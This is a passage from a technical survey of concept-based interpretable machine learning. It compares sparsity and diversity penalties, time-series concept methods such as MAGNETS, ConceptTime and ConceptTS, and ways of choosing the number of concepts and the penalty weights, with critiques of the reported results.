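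One remedy, which builds on *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023), gives each image its own on-off switch for each concept. A small linear layer computes the probability that each concept is on, and during training the model sets the switches at random using these probabilities. A penalty pulls the probabilities towards a low value, 0.0001 in the experiments, so a concept stays on only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. After training, the model uses every concept with a probability above 5%.

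In the earlier single-level version of the model, the switches left 14% of the concepts active on ImageNet and raised accuracy from 75.2% to 76.6%. On the bird images, they left 19% active and lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 78.9%. The concepts were the names of the classes, so 14% on ImageNet still means about 140 names per photograph. When Schrodi and colleagues applied the switches to their discovered concepts on ImageNet, 67% stayed active and accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 1.4% and 79.3% for the top-k gate.

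The objection concerns where the penalty acts, and an L1 penalty can also act on switches for each image. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) compares this use of L1 with random switches and with an L0 penalty, which counts active concepts. The concept scores came from either a classifier trained on labelled attributes or CLIP, a model that compares images with text. *Precision* here is the share of active concepts that human annotators also marked as present. The table shows results for the birds, which have 312 possible attributes.

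| Concept scores | Method | Active concepts | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 6 | 18% | 58.7% |
| CLIP | L0 | 51 | 15% | 76.6% |
| CLIP | Random switches | 14 | 20% | 69.7% |
| Trained on labels | L1 | 23 | 44% | 71.2% |
| Trained on labels | L0 | 56 | 33% | 73.5% |
| Trained on labels | Random switches | 12 | 53% | 69.6% |

The most accurate model was also the least precise. About 85% of its active concepts were wrong. The two example birds that Panousis and Marcos show have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so choosing at random would be right about 9% of the time. The methods reached similar accuracy when they used equally many concepts, so accuracy and sparsity together aren't enough to tell which model has the right concepts. Random switches did best on the birds, but L1 did better with CLIP scores on photographs of scenes.

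Panousis and Marcos also showed 50 people the active concepts for 30 images each and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Average trust in a method correlated strongly with its precision (0.94) and only moderately with sparsity. People tended to trust the more accurate methods less.

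## Concepts in time series

One of ProbChecklist's heart-rate concepts reacted mainly to hours 11 to 16, so it would miss a sudden rise at hour 4. Such a rise can also take one hour or five, so a concept for it can't have a fixed position or length.

Concepts are harder to identify in time series than in images. A bird in a photograph has visible edges, whatever its position and size, and most people can name its beak, whereas a stretch of brain recording has no obvious edges and few people could say what it shows. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a circular problem, because defining a pattern requires knowing where it starts and ends, but finding those points requires knowing the pattern. A pattern's meaning can also depend on what came before it. For example, a flat stretch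 is unremarkable after a quiet period but surprising right after a spike.

### Summary statistics and learned masks

Optimal Summaries, a 2022 method for clinical records, ignores position in time. It builds its concepts from statistics of a whole signal, such as its mean, its slope or how long it stays above a threshold. Training adjusts parameters such as the threshold. A sparsity penalty reduces the number of statistics in each concept, and a cosine penalty makes the concepts less similar to each other.

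*When, How Long and How Much?* (Forest, Wei and Fink, 2025) adapted Optimal Summaries to predict a number and tested it on artificial signals. In the simplest dataset, the target was the area under a signal while it was above 0.5. Without penalties, the method explained 99% of the variation in the target. In another dataset, the target was the area under one signal while a second signal was above 0.5. The method explained only 28% of the variation there, because each of its statistics describes only one signal.

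With both penalty weights set to 0.1, it explained 81% of the variation in the simplest dataset and none in the other three, where it did no better than always predicting the average. Forest and colleagues didn't tune the weights for each dataset, so lower weights might have worked.

Their own model, MAGNETS, lets a neural network choose which time steps to use for each input. The network produces ten masks per signal, each a list of zeros and ones. MAGNETS adds up the readings that a mask selects and combines the sums into concepts:

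$$z_{c,m} = \sum_t m_{c,m,t}\,x_{c,t}, \qquad h_k = b_k + \sum_{c,m}\beta_{c,m,k}\,z_{c,m}.$$

Here $m_{c,m,t}$ is 1 if mask $m$ selects time $t$ in signal $c$, and $\beta_{c,m,k}$ is the weight of that mask in concept $k$. The prediction is a weighted sum of three concepts. A sum of 6 could come from two readings of 3 or six readings of 1, so a user needs to look at the mask to tell a short, strong pattern from a long, weak one.

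The penalties act on the weights, arranged as a matrix $\beta$ with one column per concept:

$$\lambda_{\text{spars}}\lVert\beta\rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{ortho}}\lVert\beta^\top\beta - I\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term makes concepts sparse by encouraging each to use few masked sums. The second makes them distinct by pushing the columns to be perpendicular. It also pushes each column to have length 1, which makes it harder to satisfy the first term by shrinking all the weights.

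The table shows the prediction error on four real datasets, each in its own units.

| Data | Ordinary network | MAGNETS, no penalties | MAGNETS, both weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household power use | 142.4 | 153.2 | 153.2 |
| Wind turbine output | 23.4 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Bridge damage | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Benzene level | 0.40 | 1.33 | 1.20 |

The penalties barely increased the error, and on two datasets the error was lower with them. This is partly because MAGNETS computes each concept as a weighted sum of masked signals and its prediction as a weighted sum of the concepts, so the prediction is itself a weighted sum of the masked signals. That sum can be divided among three concepts in many ways without changing the prediction, and the penalties can favour the tidier ones.

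However, the second term compares the concepts' weights rather than their masks. If two heart-rate masks select the same hours, a concept that uses one mask and a concept that uses the other are duplicates, even though their weights are perpendicular.

The network that chooses the masks is also opaque. Suppose the readings are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the right answer is 7. The network could select the 3 and the 4 just because they add up to 7. There is little sign of this on the artificial data, where the masks closely matched the regions that defined the target. The real datasets have no known regions, so the same check isn't possible there.

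### Shapelets that resemble real data

A *shapelet* is a short subsequence that helps tell classes apart, such as a characteristic bump in a heartbeat. A model slides it along the signal and records the best match, so it can find the pattern anywhere. Early methods searched the training data for shapelets, which took time proportional to $n^2T^4$ for $n$ signals of length $T$. Later methods learn shapelets by adjusting them gradually, which is much faster, but the learned shapelets often don't resemble any part of the data.

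*Learning Interpretable Shapelets for Time Series Classification through Adversarial Regularization* (Wang, Emonet and colleagues, 2019) adds a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish shapelets from real pieces of training signals. Each round of training first improves the classifier, then improves the discriminator, and finally changes the shapelets so that the discriminator is more likely to classify them as real.

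In the published plots, these shapelets follow real signals much more closely than those from the earlier learning method. Average accuracy on 85 datasets was 76%, compared with 77% for the earlier method and 80% for the same classifier without the discriminator. Making the shapelets realistic therefore lowered accuracy by about four points on average, though the drop varied. On Adiac, which has 37 classes, accuracy fell from 77% to 40%. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the shapelets better.

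Even a realistic shapelet can be misleading, because this classifier measures a match by multiplying corresponding values and adding the results. For the shapelet (1, 2, 1), an identical piece of signal scores 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, but a flat piece at (5, 5, 5) scores 5 + 10 + 5 = 20, even though it looks nothing like the shapelet. The earlier learning method avoided this problem by using squared distance, which is 0 for the identical piece and 41 for the flat one.

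The method has no penalty to make shapelets distinct. The discriminator might discourage copies a little, since real pieces of signal vary, but it scores one shapelet at a time, so several can converge to the same realistic shape. The method also has no sparsity penalty, and it learns 60 shapelets per class, or 2,220 for Adiac's 390 training signals. Wang and colleagues show users only the two or three that matter most to a decision, and suggest that future work add a penalty to remove unnecessary shapelets.

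### Statements in temporal logic

The concepts in *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) already have an exact meaning, whereas someone still has to interpret a shapelet. Each concept is a formula in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "the heart rate goes above 120 at some point in the first 24 hours".

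The concept activation is the statement's *robustness*, a number that is positive if the statement is true and larger the more clearly it is true. Suppose a patient's heart rate ranges from 80 to 130. "Above 120 at some point" has a robustness of 130 − 120 = 10, and "above 120 all the time" has a robustness of 80 − 120 = −40. Neither statement depends on when the rate peaks, so both handle variation in position well.

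The method builds its set of concepts by generating random statements and calculating the robustness of each on a fixed collection of signals. It keeps a new statement only if its list of robustness values has a low enough cosine similarity with the lists for the statements already chosen. Suppose four patients' heart rates peak at 90, 110, 130 and 150. "Above 120 at some point" has robustness values (−30, −10, 10, 30), and "above 121 at some point" has (−31, −11, 9, 29). Their cosine similarity is 0.999, so the method would reject the second statement as redundant.

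Because this check compares activations across many signals, it can find duplicates that a gradient penalty misses. However, the signals are fixed in advance, so two statements that differ on them may still agree on every patient in a particular hospital.

Sparsity comes from limiting the length of each statement, preferring the simpler of two similar ones and showing the user only the most relevant, although the classifier still uses the whole set. Ferfoglia and colleagues plan experiments on datasets from a public archive but give no accuracy figures, so it isn't yet clear how much accuracy a model loses when restricted to such statements.

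### Sparse autoencoders for signals

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot et al., 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to explain an existing model, which it treats as a black box. To see what a concept does, it changes the concept's activation, rebuilds the signal and checks how the model's prediction changes.

JumpReLU thresholds and an L0 penalty enforce sparsity by limiting how many concepts are active for each input. Oublal and colleagues also tried a top-k limit but found that it often left some concepts never active.

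A contrastive term helps keep concepts distinct. It rewards similar effects on the black box's prediction from changes to the same concept, and different effects from changes to different concepts. This could separate concepts that ought to have the same effect, such as a fever and a fast heart rate, which may both raise a patient's predicted risk. The term also can't work for a black box that outputs a single positive number, because it compares predictions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for any two positive numbers.

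Oublal and colleagues removed parts of the loss on an artificial dataset where they knew which time steps mattered. They measured how well the explanations picked out those steps, with 1 being perfect:

| Training loss | Match with the true time steps | Effect of removing relevant concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 0.741 | 2.12 |
| Without the contrastive term | 0.638 | 1.91 |
| Without matching the black box's predictions | 0.531 | 1.31 |
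| Reconstruction and sparsity only | 0.521 | 1.21 |

The last column shows how much the black box's output changed when the researchers switched off the most important concepts. A plain sparse autoencoder did much worse than the full model on both measures. This makes sense because training for reconstruction favours concepts that describe the signal, including parts the black box ignores. But the full model's two scores are identical to those the paper reports for an energy dataset, so one pair may be mislabelled.

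Removing TimeSAE's concepts changed the output more than removing any other method's concepts on three of five real datasets. On the other two, removing the concepts of CounTS, an earlier method, had a slightly larger effect. None of these tests measures whether the concepts duplicate each other or whether people understand them. To name concepts, the researchers train another classifier on labelled examples. They also released a dataset of long jumpers' movements in which experts marked phases such as take-off and landing, which could help others test the naming step.

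### ConceptTime: dividing a signal where it is surprising

Abeywickrama and colleagues' model, ConceptTime, tries to solve the circular problem of patterns and boundaries with a forecaster, a small neural network that predicts the next reading from earlier ones. The forecaster learns from unlabeled signals and then stays fixed.

For each time $t$ and channel $c$ (one of the signals recorded together), it predicts a mean $\mu_{t,c}$ and a variance $\sigma_{t,c}^2$, which shows how uncertain it is. The *predictive surprise* compares this with the actual reading and averages over the $C$ channels:

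$$s_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\Big(\log\sigma_{t,c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,r_{t,c}^2\Big), \qquad r_{t,c} = \frac{x_{t,c}-\mu_{t,c}}{\sigma_{t,c}}.$$

Here $r_{t,c}$ is the forecaster's error, measured in predicted standard deviations. Suppose the forecaster predicts a heart rate of 80 and the actual rate is 90. If the predicted standard deviation is 2, the error is 5 standard deviations and the surprise is 0.69 + 12.5 = 13.2. If the predicted standard deviation is 10, the error is 1 standard deviation and the surprise is 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8. Surprise is highest when the forecaster predicts a small standard deviation but makes a large error. An extra training term keeps the predicted standard deviation in line with the actual errors.

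ConceptTime then divides the signal into a set number of segments, each 8 to 40 readings long. It places the boundaries to maximize their total surprise within these limits. Suppose it has to place two boundaries and the surprise is 5 at reading 20, 4 at reading 21 and 3 at reading 35. It chooses readings 20 and 35, because 20 and 21 are too close together.

Next, it describes each segment with $2C + 13$ numbers of three kinds:

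- **What the forecaster expected:** the average predicted mean and variance for each channel, and the segment's length.
- **The shape of the errors:** eight measures, such as the main frequency and how often the error changes sign.
- **How surprise developed:** four measures, including when it peaked.

Finally, it sorts the segments into 8, 16 or 32 clusters, which are the concepts. It uses a *Gaussian mixture*, which gives each cluster a centre and a spread along each dimension of the description. The centre works as a prototype, and users can look at the training segments closest to it.

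A new segment can belong partly to several concepts. For example, if its distances from three prototypes are 1, 2 and 4, and the temperature is 1, its activations are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The temperature sets how sharply activations fall with distance. A small transformer predicts the class from the activations of all the segments in order, and it is the only part trained on labels.

### Results on 17 benchmarks

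The researchers used 17 benchmarks, which cover phone recordings of human activity, brain recordings of seizures and sleep, ten datasets from a public archive, and vibrations from a machine under four operating conditions. The table gives accuracy on the first 13.

| Data | Best conventional model | ConceptTime | ConceptTime with equal segments | Best other interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
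| Human activity | 97.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 84.1% |
| Seizures | 98.3% | 98.4% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Sleep stages | 85.9% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Ten archive datasets | 75.4% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 59.8% |

ConceptTime was the best interpretable model throughout. It matched the best conventional model on seizures but was about eight points behind on activity and sleep. Segments of varying length did better than segments of equal length by three to six points.

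With 1% of the labels, ConceptTime reached 97.9% on the seizure data, more than any conventional model. But in a stricter comparison on the activity data, where every model had the same labelled examples, it scored 65.7% with 1% of the labels, while the conventional model MiniRocket scored 86.3%.

The researchers used the machine data to test whether concepts still work when conditions change. A model trained under one condition and applied directly to another averaged 67.6%, with results from 30% to 99%. When they kept the concepts and retrained only the classifier, using 5% of the new labels, the average rose to 91.1%. A new forecaster raised it to 94.4%, compared with 90.8% for a conventional model. The clusters therefore seem reusable, at least for the same kind of machine.

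The segments may be too short for some signals. A sleep recording has 3,000 readings over 30 seconds, so a limit of 40 readings per segment means at least 75 segments, none longer than 0.4 seconds. A slow wave of deep sleep usually lasts longer than that, so it would be split between segments. With 32 concepts, the user would also have at least 2,400 activations to examine for those 30 seconds.

### What the activity ablation measures

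Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that segments are best described by how they depart from expectations. Their most striking evidence is from the activity data, where they kept the segments and the number of concepts the same and changed only the description:

| Description of each segment | Activity | Seizures | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the raw signal | 42.7% | 94.6% | 59.0% |
| Distribution of values | 72.8% | 97.2% | 72.3% |
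| What the forecaster expected | 87.7% | 96.4% | 74.4% |
| Expectations, errors and surprise | 85.7% | 98.0% | 74.8% |
| All of the above | 82.8% | 96.7% | 78.3% |

The gap between 87.7% and 42.7% is weaker support than it looks, because the better description contains no measure of surprise. It consists of the forecaster's average prediction and uncertainty for each channel, plus the segment's length. A good forecaster's average prediction will be close to the signal's actual average. The phone was worn at the waist, and its accelerometer also registers gravity, so the average reading on each axis can help distinguish lying down from standing. Adding the error and surprise measures lowered accuracy on this dataset by two points.

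A fairer test would compare the predicted averages with the actual averages of each channel. The seizure data better indicate what surprise adds, since the errors and surprise measures raised accuracy from 96.4% to 98.0%. On the sleep data, they added only 0.4 percentage points.

Surprise also isn't essential for placing the boundaries. Replacing it with either of two other signals from the same forecaster, its uncertainty or the change in its predictions from one step to the next, changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points. Surprise was best only on the seizure data. The forecaster seems useful, but the evidence that surprise itself makes better concepts is modest.

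### Clustering instead of a diversity penalty

ConceptTime's concepts differ even without a diversity penalty because the mixture has to fit many different segments with a limited number of clusters. Two identical clusters fit the data only as well as one with their combined weight, and moving them apart usually improves the fit, so exact copies are unlikely to last.

This approach has no penalty weight to tune, and making the concepts distinct doesn't compete with prediction during training. The labels also don't shape the clusters directly, which reduces the risk of concept leakage. They still have some influence, because the number of segments and the type of description were chosen using validation accuracy.

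The disadvantage is that the clusters depend on which segments are common. If 95% of a patient's segments are quiet, the mixture may fit best with several clusters for slightly different kinds of quiet and a single cluster for all the rare events. A clinician would probably want the opposite. Training on labels could correct this, but here the method uses labels only after the clusters are fixed.

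Distinct clusters don't have to look different. ConceptTime can put segments with visibly different waveforms in the same cluster because the forecaster predicted them equally well. This is deliberate, but it makes the concepts harder to name from examples. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that people have to work out what each prototype means after training, but didn't test whether people could.

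Each segment usually has one or a few strong concept activations, so the activations are fairly sparse. This sparsity comes from the distances rather than from a penalty, and the activations are never exactly zero. The number of concepts is also small. But the classifier is a transformer that can combine any concepts in any segments, so sparse activations don't make its reasoning easy to follow.

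The clusters can also help detect segments that resemble none of the prototypes. The activations alone can't do this, because they would be the same if the three distances in the earlier example were 11, 12 and 14 instead of 1, 2 and 4. ConceptTime therefore reports a *fidelity score*, which falls as the average distance to the nearest prototype grows. On activity data with heavy added noise, the score separated noisy from clean recordings almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. It was much worse at detecting real changes in machine conditions, with an AUROC of 0.67. On the seizure data, it was worse than the classifier's own confidence at identifying wrong predictions, so a high score indicates that a signal resembles the prototypes but not that the prediction is correct.

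### Concepts from a language model

*ConceptTS* (Jiang, Chen and Liu, 2026) avoids the naming problem by choosing the names first. It gives a large language model statistics about the data and asks it for yes-or-no concepts, each with a short program that decides whether the concept is true. The programs then label all the training data, so the language model is needed only once. The method discards concepts that are true too often or too rarely and trains a network to predict the rest.

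They used this method to forecast fine-particle pollution in Beijing. Some concepts describe the recent past, some the whole forecast period, and others short blocks within it. The concept "Is calm block", for example, means that the wind stays low. When the researchers raised its activation from 0 to 1 in two example forecasts, the predicted pollution rose, as expected when there is little wind to disperse it.

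At the main test site, ConceptTS had an average error of 12.7 micrograms per cubic metre, close to the 12.3 of the best conventional model. All the models in this test received the *future* weather and the future levels of other pollutants as inputs. With past data only, ConceptTS had an error of 55.6, compared with 54.8 for the best conventional model.

The error of 12.7 also depends on a side channel that lets information bypass the concepts. Without that channel, the same model's error was 33.1. When the researchers penalised the side channel heavily, the error was 15.4 with or without it. That is a better estimate of how accurate the concepts are on their own, and about 25% higher than the best conventional model's error.

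The concepts' activations carry more information than their names describe. In a model without the side channel, replacing the activations with the true answers raised the error from 15.4 to 23.3. Jiang and colleagues think the activations record degrees, such as "very cold" or "slightly cold", which yes-or-no answers leave out. A user who corrects a concept could therefore make the forecast worse, as in Koh and colleagues' x-ray model with barely supervised concepts.

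The network also learned some concepts much better than others. It identified cold periods almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but scored only 0.60 for "forecast warming" and 0.67 for "forecast pressure rising". The researchers attribute the low scores to the labelling programs, which use only summary statistics such as the average and slope, and so can't describe a curve's shape well. This is a serious limitation, because changes over time are much of the reason for using signals.

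Nothing in ConceptTS's loss makes concepts distinct. One of its seven terms stops an activation from being nearly the same for every input, but none compares two concepts. The published list includes concepts for both "calm" and "very calm" blocks, and for both "night-time" and "late-night" ones. The loss also has no sparsity penalty on the concepts. The list has 47 concepts for each of 16 blocks, plus 38 other concepts, for a total of 790 activations per forecast.

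### Matching the concepts people use

De Felice and colleagues argue that time-series models need concepts like those in ConceptTS, whose meaning is fixed in advance. They call this *semantic alignment*. A model's variable $U_t$ is aligned with a human concept $C_t$ if the two are equal at every time, given the signal so far:

$$P(U_t = C_t \mid x_{\le t}) = 1.$$

De Felice and colleagues distinguish two kinds of concept. An *instantaneous* concept describes the current situation, such as a machine overheating. A *dynamic* concept is one whose future the user also wants to predict, such as thermal stress, the machine's cumulative exposure to heat. A dynamic concept has to keep its meaning as the model projects it forwards. If each hourly step had a 95% chance of preserving the meaning, the chance of preserving it over 24 steps would be only 29%. They therefore propose a training term that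 compares projected concepts with their true later values, in addition to the usual terms for the label and the current concepts.

Alignment also covers how the concepts affect each other. An engineer may know that more thermal stress never reduces wear without knowing the exact formula that links the two. The model should satisfy such constraints, either by design or through a penalty.

By this standard, ConceptTime isn't aligned, because nobody specifies what its clusters should mean. TimeSAE isn't aligned either. De Felice and colleagues doubt that explaining a black box afterwards can be enough, because the explanation is a different model from the one that makes the prediction. ConceptTS comes closer, but its activations don't equal the yes-or-no concepts they are named after.

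The definition is very strict, and the argument for it is theoretical rather than based on a trial with users. The definition also requires people to already know the right concepts. That is reasonable for overheating but less so for brain recordings, where a method like ConceptTime might find patterns that nobody has named.

Concepts can be semantically aligned without being distinct or sparse. Overheating and thermal stress depend on the same temperature readings, but an engineer needs both concepts, because a machine can be cool now and still be close to failure after weeks of heat.

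## Choosing the number of concepts and the strength of the penalties

Anyone who trains a concept-based model has to decide how many concepts it learns and how much weight each penalty gets. For ProbChecklist, the choices are the number of concepts per signal, the required count $T$ and two penalty weights. Trying five values for the number of concepts, three for $T$ and four for each weight takes 240 training runs, or 1,200 if each is repeated five times. At 46 minutes a run, as on the digit task with 16 concepts, the 1,200 runs would take 38 days of computing.

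Choosing these settings one at a time takes less computation but is risky because they affect each other. With more concepts, a penalty averaged over pairs gives each duplicate pair less weight, and the best $T$ also changes.

### ProbChecklist with one to five concepts per image

Makhija and colleagues varied the number of concepts per image on the four-digit task, without penalties:

| Concepts per image | Accuracy before rounding | Checklist accuracy |
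|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 96.9% | 92.8% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 96.7% |

Before rounding, accuracy levels off at two concepts per image. The third mainly makes the checklist less sensitive to rounding.

The true rule needs only one yes-or-no concept per image, such as "the second digit is odd", and a count of three, although Makhija and colleagues conclude that one concept can't represent everything that matters in an image. The smallest model had four concepts and $T = 3$, so it could have expressed the rule exactly. Training didn't find it, perhaps because there are fewer ways to reach a good solution with fewer concepts. Choosing by accuracy therefore gives the wrong number of concepts on this task, the only one where we know the right number.

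Using more concepts per signal hardly changed the checklist's accuracy at predicting sepsis, which was 63.7%, 63.0% and 63.7% with one, two and three concepts. Always answering "no" is about 63% accurate. Before rounding, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 60.8%. These results give no reason to give a clinician 30 items instead of ten.

Makhija and colleagues used the same number of concepts for every signal, but suggest that experts could choose it separately for each. A signal that is usually stable, or a blood test that hospitals run rarely, may need fewer concepts than heart rate. They also planned to remove concepts that were almost never true, but found none and took this as a sign of quality. This check can't detect duplicate concepts, because a duplicate is true exactly as often as the original.

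Accuracy was also a poor guide to the number of concepts in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which tested 10 to 50 concepts on text. Accuracy barely changed, but above 20, the concepts became less meaningful and less distinct. Even with 20, only a little over half were clearly meaningful.

### Too few concepts merge and too many split

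A model with too few concepts can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several meanings into one concept. Suppose 30% of images show a dog that isn't a golden retriever, 10% show a golden retriever and the rest show neither. "Dog" and "golden retriever" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and an image of a retriever contains both. If an autoencoder's only concept represents "dog" perfectly, the average squared error is 0.100, all of it from the retrievers. Tilting the concept 17 degrees towards "golden retriever" reduces the error to 0.070, even though the concept then describes most dogs slightly worse.

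*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies this kind of example and calls the effect *hedging*. An L1 penalty on activations doesn't prevent hedging here because retrievers are always dogs, so the mixed concept is active no more often than a pure one. A strong enough L1 penalty did prevent it when two concepts were only weakly correlated and could each occur alone. In sparse autoencoders trained on language models, hedging was worst with 4,096 concepts or fewer, but some remained with 65,536.

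Too many concepts cause the opposite problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of shapes in three colours and three forms. Six concepts, such as "blue" and "square", can describe every shape with two active at a time, while nine concepts, such as "blue square", need only one. A sparsity penalty on the number of active concepts per input therefore favours the nine combinations, although a person would probably find the six simpler.

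Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2, a small language model. An autoencoder with 1,536 concepts had 657 with no close match in one with 768, so the smaller one had missed some information. The other 879 overlapped with concepts the smaller one already had. In a much larger autoencoder, a concept for Einstein could be split into simpler ones, including science, fame and Germany. They conclude that no single size is right and that users should choose one to suit their task.

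A broad concept can also miss some of its cases when a more specific concept covers them. Chanin and colleagues describe a concept for US cities that does not activate on New York because New York has its own concept. In a checklist, "fast heart rate" might be blank for the patients with the fastest heart rates because a more specific item covers them, so they would get one tick instead of the two they should get.

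*Med-SegLens* (2026) provides similar evidence from medical images. It compared sparse autoencoders of three sizes, each twice as large as the last. The middle size gave the best balance. The smallest learned broad, mixed concepts, while the largest learned fragmented ones and left many permanently inactive.

The strength of the sparsity penalty affects how many concepts a model uses. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained autoencoders with 32 to 1,024 concepts on a network of 64 units. With an L1 penalty weight of 0.01, the number of concepts in use kept growing with the size of the autoencoder. With weights of 0.1 or more, it levelled off, but a weight of 10 removed the concepts entirely.

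Too strict a limit on the number of concepts per input can also corrupt the concepts that remain. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created data from 50 known concepts, with 11 active on average. An autoencoder that could use 11 concepts per input recovered all 50. With 18, many were still correct, but with five, every learned concept was a mixture. The mixtures had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true concepts under the same limit, so training with too strict a limit moves away from the true concepts.

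These autoencoders limit the number of concepts per input, whereas ProbChecklist's sparsity penalty limits how many input values each concept uses. The autoencoder results are a reason to be cautious about strong penalties in general, but they don't show which weights would suit ProbChecklist.

### When real concepts are correlated

Heart rate and breathing rate both rise in a fever, but a clinician needs to know each one. If a model's concepts must be uncorrelated, they can't include both rates unchanged.

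Let $H$ and $B$ be a patient's heart rate and breathing rate, measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.8. If the first concept is $H$, the second can't be $B$, but it can be $B - 0.8H$, which is uncorrelated with $H$. This is how it would describe three patients:

| Patient | $H$ | $B$ | $B - 0.8H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Fast heart rate only | 2 | 0 | −1.6 |
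| Fast breathing only | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The patient with a fever is breathing much faster than normal but gets an activation of 0. The second patient is breathing normally but appears to be breathing slowly. The new concept represents how fast someone breathes relative to their heart rate, rather than their breathing rate alone.

In this example, a penalty on overlapping inputs would discourage the distortion that the correlation penalty encourages. $H$ depends only on the heart-rate signal and $B$ only on the breathing signal, so their gradient attributions have a cosine similarity of 0. If we treat each rate as one input, replacing $B$ with $B - 0.8H$ raises the absolute cosine similarity to 0.62.

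Using both penalties doesn't guarantee the right concepts either. $H + B$ and $H - B$ satisfy both because they are uncorrelated and, like the earlier sum and difference of two readings, have perpendicular attributions. But neither is heart rate or breathing rate. A separate extractor for each signal would rule this pair out.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) found much the same pattern in images. It covered 4,260 models, mostly autoencoders trained without labels to learn independent concepts. In one dataset, an object's size was strongly correlated with the viewing angle. The models typically learned one concept that changed size and angle together, and another for the remaining differences between the two.

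The researchers scored how hard it was to separate each pair of properties. Size and angle scored 0.38 when they were strongly correlated and 0.08 when they were uncorrelated, while a typical other pair scored about 0.09. The effect was much smaller on two other datasets, where the correlated pair scored 0.17 compared with 0.13 for a typical pair on one, and 0.20 compared with 0.16 on the other.

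They also proved that when the true concepts are correlated, a model that assumes independent concepts can fit the data perfectly only by mixing the true ones. If the model kept them separate and independent, it would generate combinations that are rare or absent in the data, such as a large object seen from an angle where only small ones appear.

Träuble and colleagues used size and angle labels for 100 images to fit a linear correction to the two mixed concepts, which improved the score from 0.38 to 0.17. For the hospital example, labelling 100 patients might be more useful than another round of tuning.

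Other methods avoid penalising correlation itself. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) require only that the concepts can occur in every combination, however rare some combinations are. They report relative improvements of more than 60% over earlier methods in some tests. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) uses labels to penalise only the dependence between concepts that the correlation in the data doesn't explain. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains concepts so that recombining them gives valid images. Its score for separating concepts fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when some of the true properties were correlated.

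*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about sparse dictionaries, the sets of directions that sparse autoencoders learn. A concept tends to be stable if the others can still take their full range of values when it is off. Fast heart rate and fast breathing can meet this condition if each sometimes occurs alone. "Dog" and "golden retriever" can't, because an image without a dog can't show a retriever, and this helps explain why broad concepts split.

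### A selection procedure without concept labels

A practitioner without concept labels can still narrow down the settings. A sensible first step is to train several times without penalties, changing only the *random seed*, which determines the initial weights and other random choices, to see how much accuracy varies by chance. With two concepts per image, ProbChecklist's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With five runs per setting, the standard error of the difference in mean accuracy between two settings is $1.6\sqrt{2/5}$, or about one point, so a difference of less than two points could easily be chance. On the sepsis signals, where the standard deviation was up to 3.4 points, the difference would have to be about four points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

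One way to choose the number of concepts is to add them one at a time until they stop helping. AnyBottle stops adding concepts when its accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, when accuracy and fit have not improved for several rounds, or when no useful candidate remains. Stammer and colleagues then train the final classifier on the start of the ordered list, cut at a random length, so that it works with the first five concepts, the first ten or any other number. A single model therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against number of concepts, which shows how many concepts the task needs but not whether each has one meaning.

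The next step is to raise the penalty weights gradually. Makhija and colleagues do this within each training run to make training more stable, though they don't report a comparison with fixed weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a similar idea on their artificial data by changing the number of active concepts during training. The model learned the right concepts when this number fell from 20 to the correct 11, but got many wrong when it rose from two to 11, so starting with weak penalties seems safer.

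It also makes sense to compare separate runs with different final weights, using smaller steps where the results change quickly. On the digits, that would mean trying several sparsity weights between 1 and 10. Changing one weight at a time shows which penalty lowers accuracy, but it can miss combinations that work well.

The practitioner can then plot accuracy against overlap and sparsity, with one point per run and a line showing the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. The measures of overlap and sparsity should include more than the penalties themselves, which can fall without the concepts improving. The ratio of L1 to L2 norms and the correlations between activations are useful additions. A high correlation between two concepts is a reason to look at cases where they disagree before deciding whether to delete one. If the disagreements are informative, as with heart rate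 and breathing rate, both concepts may be worth keeping.

A reasonable choice is the weakest penalty beyond which overlap hardly falls, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable. A plot of accuracy against overlap shows how much accuracy is lost as overlap is reduced, but it can't show that the concepts are correct. Plots of sparsity against reconstruction error can't show this either, and choosing by them would have meant rejecting the true concepts in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment. In their data, the average cosine between learned directions was lowest at the correct sparsity. However, this measure was helped by the true directions being perpendicular, and the directions of real concepts may not be.

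The promising settings then need more random seeds, this time to compare the concepts themselves. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, match the concepts from two runs one to one and calculate

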